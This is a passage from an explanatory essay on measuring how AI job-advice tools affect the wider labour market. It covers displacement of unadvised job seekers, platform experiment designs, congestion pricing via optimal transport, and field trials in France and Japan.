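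As the imaginary 50-town experiment showed, the rate also depends on how many people have advice. For every 100 job seekers, the figures are:

| Share advised | Jobs gained by advised people | Jobs lost by unadvised people | Displacement rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each advised person adds 0.04 jobs to the total in every row, but the displacement rate falls from 0.6 to zero. An agency that advised everyone and used the top row's rate would report 1.6 extra jobs instead of four.

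Real experiments disagree at least as much. The French job placement programme had very little net benefit, which implies a displacement rate close to one, whereas Altmann and colleagues found no losses among unadvised people in Denmark. Suppose a trial finds that an AI adviser helps five more users in every 100 find jobs. With a displacement rate of 0.9, the net gain is half a job, and with a rate of zero, it is five jobs. A developer who can choose the rate will be tempted to use the Danish rate, so it would be better for a funder or regulator to set it or require a range.

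Multiplying every adviser's score by the same average rate, even a good one, leaves their ranking unchanged. An adviser that helps fill neglected vacancies would get the same discount as one that helps people win jobs with 60 other applicants. To tell these advisers apart, we need a correction that depends on what each one does.

### Randomising vacancies as well as people

Job sites are better placed than AI developers because they can see both applicants and vacancies, and so can randomise either. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares randomising customers with randomising listings in a model of an online marketplace. It shows that randomising either side gives the right answer when that side is very scarce.

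Suppose a site has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, and every vacancy will fill whatever happens. If the site gives writing help to half the job seekers, they may get 25 of the jobs and the others 15, as in Town A, and the help will seem to have created ten jobs. If the site instead offers the help to anyone applying for 20 randomly chosen vacancies, those 20 will all fill, and so will the other 20. The difference between the two sets of vacancies is zero, which is the true effect on the number of jobs.

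The reverse happens when there are 40 nurses and far more than 40 suitable vacancies. One nurse's success then leaves plenty of openings for the others, so the site can safely randomise nurses. If it randomised vacancies instead, the vacancies that got help would draw nurses away from those that didn't, and the effect would look too large.

Many markets fall between these extremes. Johari and colleagues propose randomising both sides of such markets at once. They show that suitable versions of this design are unbiased at both extremes and have relatively low bias in between.

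*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) gives two conditions under which randomising the scarcer side removes the main part of the bias. The first is that nearly everyone or everything on that side finds a match. The second, which applies when customers are scarce, is that their preferred choices aren't concentrated on the same few listings. Even in a town with plenty of jobs, an AI adviser could break the second condition by sending most of its users to the same vacancies.

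These results may not carry over fully to hiring. In the 2026 paper, listings have no preferences about who takes them. That assumption is reasonable for holiday flats but not for jobs, since an employer may leave a post empty if nobody suitable applies. The developer of a general AI adviser would also need a job site's cooperation to run either experiment.

### Estimating spillovers from prices

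Sometimes advice affects other people by changing a price. If it leads freelancers to offer more hours, for example, the going rate may fall for everyone. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Kuang and Wager, 2021) shows how to estimate such spillovers within a single large market, without untreated towns for comparison.

Their method adds small random price changes to an ordinary randomised trial. Online marketplaces already do something similar when they give randomly chosen people coupons or bonuses. The trial shows how the advice changes people's outcomes and how much they buy or sell at current prices. The price changes show how people respond when prices move. Combining the two gives an estimate of the spillover:

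spillover = change in price caused by the advice × effect of a price change on outcomes

Suppose freelancers work 20 hours a week at £20 an hour, and advice leads each advised freelancer to offer two more hours, a direct gain of £40 a week. Suppose also that a £1 fall in the hourly rate makes freelancers offer one hour less and clients buy three hours more for each freelancer. If everyone had the advice, the rate would have to fall by about 50p for clients to buy all the hours offered. Each £1 fall costs a freelancer about £40 a week, £20 from the lower rate and £20 from the hour they no longer work, so a 50p fall costs about £20, or half the direct gain.

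Not all of that £20 is a loss to society. About £10 is a transfer to clients, who pay less for hours they would have bought anyway. The other £10 is pay the freelancer gives up by choosing to work half an hour less. So the estimate is right for freelancers' earnings but would be too harsh as a measure of total value.

The method's main weakness for job advice is that it assumes every spillover works through prices that researchers can observe. When 60 people apply for one post with a fixed salary, the winner displaces somebody without changing any price. A researcher who applied the method to salaries alone would miss this displacement. The method suits freelance sites, where pay adjusts quickly, much better than school admissions or civil service jobs.

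*A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* connects the same problem to substitution and scale effects from the theory of demand. When some workers become more attractive to employers, employers may hire them in place of other workers (the substitution effect) and may also take on more work overall (the scale effect). Comparing advised with unadvised workers mixes the two effects, and only the scale effect adds jobs.

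### A price for each vacancy

Even when salaries are fixed, we can calculate an imaginary price that measures how much a vacancy is worth to other applicants. Suppose three people are looking for work and three employers each have one vacancy. Each number is the combined value of a match to the worker and employer.

| | Clinic | School | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Eli | 9 | 5 | 4 |
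| Farah | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Congestion price | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The clinic is everybody's best match, so software that advises each person separately will send all three there. The clinic will reject two of them, and the school and the shop will get no applicants. The highest total is 23, with Dina at the school, Eli at the clinic and Farah at the shop.

The prices in the bottom row produce this arrangement. After we subtract them, Dina's best option is the school (9 − 2 = 7), Eli's is the clinic (9 − 4 = 5) and Farah's is the shop (5 − 0 = 5). Nobody pays these prices. The software uses them to reflect that a place at the clinic is valuable to other people, while nobody else needs the job at the shop.

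The mathematics comes from optimal transport, which was originally about moving goods from many sources to many destinations at the lowest total cost. *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* (Bied, Perennes and colleagues, 2021) uses it to recommend vacancies for a public employment agency. The system first uses past hiring to estimate each person's chance of getting each job, then adjusts the scores to spread recommendations more evenly across vacancies.

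Bied and colleagues designed this to choose recommendations, but similar prices could also correct an adviser's score. Suppose an adviser helps Farah get the job at the clinic, and Eli ends up in the shop. Farah's match improves from 5 to 8, a gain of 3. Subtracting the clinic job's price of 4 and adding back the shop job's price of zero gives the adviser a corrected score of −1. Eli's match drops from 9 to 4, so the total falls by 2, which means the corrected score has the right sign but understates the loss.

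The size is wrong because several sets of prices lead to the same arrangement. The clinic's price can be anything from 3 to 5, but only a price of 5 gives the true loss of 2. In a larger market with many similar applicants, the range would usually be narrower.

A correction like this would solve the ranking problem because it would lower an adviser's score a lot for crowding people into popular jobs and not at all for filling neglected vacancies. The developer would need only a list of how much to deduct for each job, supplied by a job site or public agency that has data on the whole market. It wouldn't need to identify anyone its users displaced.

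It can also credit a sorting gain, which the displacement rate can't. When Ana took the bookkeeping job from Ben, the total value rose by 4, but the formula at the start of this section gives a net gain of zero because she displaced one person. A price based on what the job was worth to Ben would leave most of Ana's gain in the score.

But the prices are only as accurate as the estimates used to set them. Software that learns from past hiring may underrate people whom employers used to overlook, and it can't set prices for vacancies missing from its data. The chance of being hired also doesn't measure the value of a match, so a system based only on such chances can't detect sorting gains.

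Most evidence for these systems comes from tests on existing data. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) built optimal transport into the training of a job recommender and tested it on two datasets from real job markets. The recommender did well at both spreading vacancies across job seekers and recommending suitable ones. *Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues) also found that optimal transport reduced congestion significantly, but qualified the improvement with "at least 'in the lab'". These tests measure how recommendations would be distributed, but not how many people would be displaced once job seekers and employers responded.

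### A large deployment in France

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to real job seekers. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French public employment service website that lists firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. In late 2019, they emailed recommendations to about 534,000 job seekers and compared them with about 267,000 who got no emails.

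They chose the recommendations with a model designed to maximise the total number of people in work in each area. It favoured occupations close to the one each person wanted and firms that expected to hire more people. It also assumed that doubling the applications to a firm would less than double its hires, so that the recommendations wouldn't send everyone to the same few employers.

Over the next four months, 15 per cent of the comparison group found a short-term job. The emails raised this by 0.14 percentage points (p = 0.09), a relative increase of 1 per cent. They had no significant effect on the chance of finding a job of any kind.

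The emails may have had little effect because people mostly didn't act on them. Job seekers applied to about 7 per cent of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that job seekers would have applied to about 6 per cent of those firms anyway. The recommendations were good. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across the site's firms without targeting.

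Behaghel and colleagues also tested for crowding by randomly recommending some firms to about 41 people each and others to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77 per cent of the time at firms with few recommendations and 0.66 per cent at firms with many (p = 0.09). This points towards crowding, but some of the 13 per cent drop is probably chance. The researchers estimate that the extra recommendations raised applications by only about 4 per cent, so even if firms had hired the same number of people either way, the success rate should have fallen by about 4 per cent.

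They tried to estimate displacement across the market in two ways: by comparing areas with and without the emails, as in the earlier French experiment, and by using differences in how exposed the unadvised job seekers were to other people's recommendations. Both estimates were too imprecise to be informative. The displacement rate is other people's losses divided by the advised group's gain. When that gain is a fraction of a percentage point, a tiny error in the losses can move the rate from zero to one. So even an experiment with 800,000 people may not yield a usable correction for advice with small effects.

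### Two recommenders from 2026

Many recommenders still judge a vacancy by its value to the person who sees it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, which reports two randomised experiments with the French employment service, describes a recommender that ranks vacancies by combining how much a job seeker would like the job with the chance that an application succeeds. This improves on systems that only predict clicks or hires.

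In simplified form, the value of seeing a vacancy is the chance of getting the job times its advantage over continuing to search, minus the cost of applying. Suppose one job has an advantage of 60 and a 10 per cent chance of success, another has an advantage of 20 and a 40 per cent chance, and applying to either costs 1. Seeing the first vacancy is worth 5 and seeing the second 7, so the second ranks higher, even though the job seeker would prefer the first job.

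In the second experiment, rankings close to this one did much better than the original algorithms, especially at getting people to click and apply. But this ranking doesn't account for congestion. As a remedy, the paper suggests optimal transport, the method used in the 2021 work led by Bied, who also worked on this paper.

A congestion price would be easy to add to the calculation. Suppose the price is 10 for the first job and 15 for the second, which many other people could get. Subtracting these prices from the jobs' advantages leaves 50 and 5. The first job is then worth 4 (10 per cent of 50, minus 1) and the second is worth 1 (40 per cent of 5, minus 1), so accounting for other applicants reverses their order.

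Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, prioritised the market as a whole. They studied Timee, a Japanese app for jobs that last a few hours or a day. Workers save the kinds of job they like and get a notification when an employer posts a matching shift. A recommender that maximised saves would often recommend popular jobs that seldom had openings, while other employers struggled to fill shifts.

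The researchers designed a recommender that shows a job less often when it has few unfilled openings. In simulations, the share of active job seekers who found work in each round was 57.6 per cent with the old approach and 70 per cent with the new one. It was 64.2 per cent with fixed limits on how often each job appeared. The New York researchers capped school recommendations for a similar reason.

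Timee then introduced the new system throughout one prefecture, Aomori, for a month in early 2026, with neighbouring Iwate as the comparison. Matches rose in Aomori relative to Iwate, while the number of jobs people saved each day hardly changed. If the researchers had judged the system by saves, they would have missed the benefit.

Because everyone in Aomori got the new system, a job that moved from one Timee user there to another would not count as a gain. The result is still less certain than the platform's size suggests, because each group had only one prefecture, and a snowstorm or a large new employer in either could look like an effect of the software. Timee also can't tell whether its extra workers took shifts that people would otherwise have found elsewhere. The share of available shifts that were filled did not detectably change, though the researchers think a change may take longer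 than a month to appear.

### Whether to add one more user

A correction that is right for an adviser's existing users can be wrong for the next one. Suppose a town has ten vacancies that nobody has applied for, and an adviser tells 20 people about them. Ten get jobs and nobody outside the group loses one, so the average displacement is zero. If the adviser then tells a twenty-first person, that person has a 10 in 21 chance of a job, but all of that chance comes from the other 20. The marginal displacement, the displacement caused by adding one more user, is therefore one.

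Munro and colleagues also distinguish the effect of treating slightly more people from the effect of treating everyone instead of no one. Their method estimates the first. Estimating the second from a single market would require predicting how people behave at prices far from any in the experiment.

A ministry needs to know the combined effect of all an adviser's users when deciding whether to close it, but the marginal effect when deciding whether to pay for another thousand users. These effects can have opposite signs. On the Danish estimates, extending the advice beyond about half of job seekers lowers total earnings, even though the advice as a whole still raises them.

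### Several advisers with the same advice

Suppose two companies each tell ten people about the same ten vacancies, and ten people get jobs. If the first company had not existed, the second company's users would have filled all ten vacancies, so the first added nothing, and the same is true of the second. But if neither company had existed, the town would have ten fewer jobs filled.

If we score each company as though the other didn't exist, they get credit for 20 jobs between them, but if we score each by what it adds to the other, they get credit for none. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages what each company adds on arrival over every possible order in which they could arrive. Whichever company arrives first adds ten jobs and the other adds none, so each averages five.

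This makes the credits add up to the true total, but it requires an estimate of what would happen with every combination of advisers. Two advisers have four combinations, counting the one with neither, and ten advisers have 1,024. The method also rewards imitation, because a third company that copies the same advice gets a third of the credit without filling another vacancy. What each company adds to the rest is a more useful measure for deciding whom to fund. By that measure, a company that sent people to five other neglected vacancies would get credit for five, and the imitator would get none.

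When companies give similar advice, they can also easily misjudge its saturation. If three companies each advise a different quarter of a town's job seekers and suggest the same occupation, the saturation of that advice is 75 per cent. A company that looked only at its own users would borrow a displacement rate for 25 per cent saturation. Its trial results could also be misleading, since people in the comparison group may be getting the same suggestion from a competitor.

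We don't know how often rival AI advisers send people to the same jobs, but Altmann and colleagues think the crowding they found in Denmark is likely to be a fundamental problem with personalised advice. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* relates this to a worry that employers using the same hiring software may all pursue the same candidates.

### Four pieces of advice

The measures can give very different results for the same advice. The table below applies them to polishing a résumé, suggesting an occupation, teaching a skill and negotiating pay. Entries marked E rest at least partly on evidence, and those marked R rest on reasoning alone.

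Some of the evidence is indirect and may not carry over to job seekers who use AI-written applications to compete for a fixed number of places. The results on how teaching a skill affects income and displacement come from the business training in Kenya, and the résumé evidence comes from a grammar checker.

The entries on pay are based only on reasoning, and they show a gap in the displacement correction. The man who negotiated an extra £2,000 took no other applicant's place, so the correction leaves his whole gain in the score, even though it is a transfer from his employer.

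| Measure | Polishing a résumé | Suggesting an occupation | Teaching a skill | Negotiating pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the user | More people hired (E) | More stable jobs for the long-term unemployed, on weak evidence (E) | Higher sales for trained shopkeepers (E) | Higher pay (R) |
| Quality or length of the match | No detectable change in employers' ratings (E) | Better if the occupation suits the user (R) | Better if the job uses the skill (R) | Same fit, perhaps a longer stay (R) |
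| Result for the whole market | No extra jobs if the number is fixed (R) | Gains shrink as more people get advice (E) | Higher total sales in markets with training (E) | Workers gain what employers lose (R) |
| Skill without the AI | None if the AI does the rewriting (R) | Little, beyond knowing about another option (R) | Depends on how the AI helps (E) | Some if the user can later negotiate alone (R) |
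| Search effort | Less per application, but perhaps more applications (R) | Less if the new occupation is less crowded (R) | More time at first, perhaps less later (R) | Slightly more time per hire (R) |
| Gain after correcting for displacement | Close to zero where places are fixed (R) | No detectable loss to unadvised people, but users crowd one another (E) | Little changed, as untrained shopkeepers had no detectable loss (E) | Unchanged, because no rival loses a place (R) |
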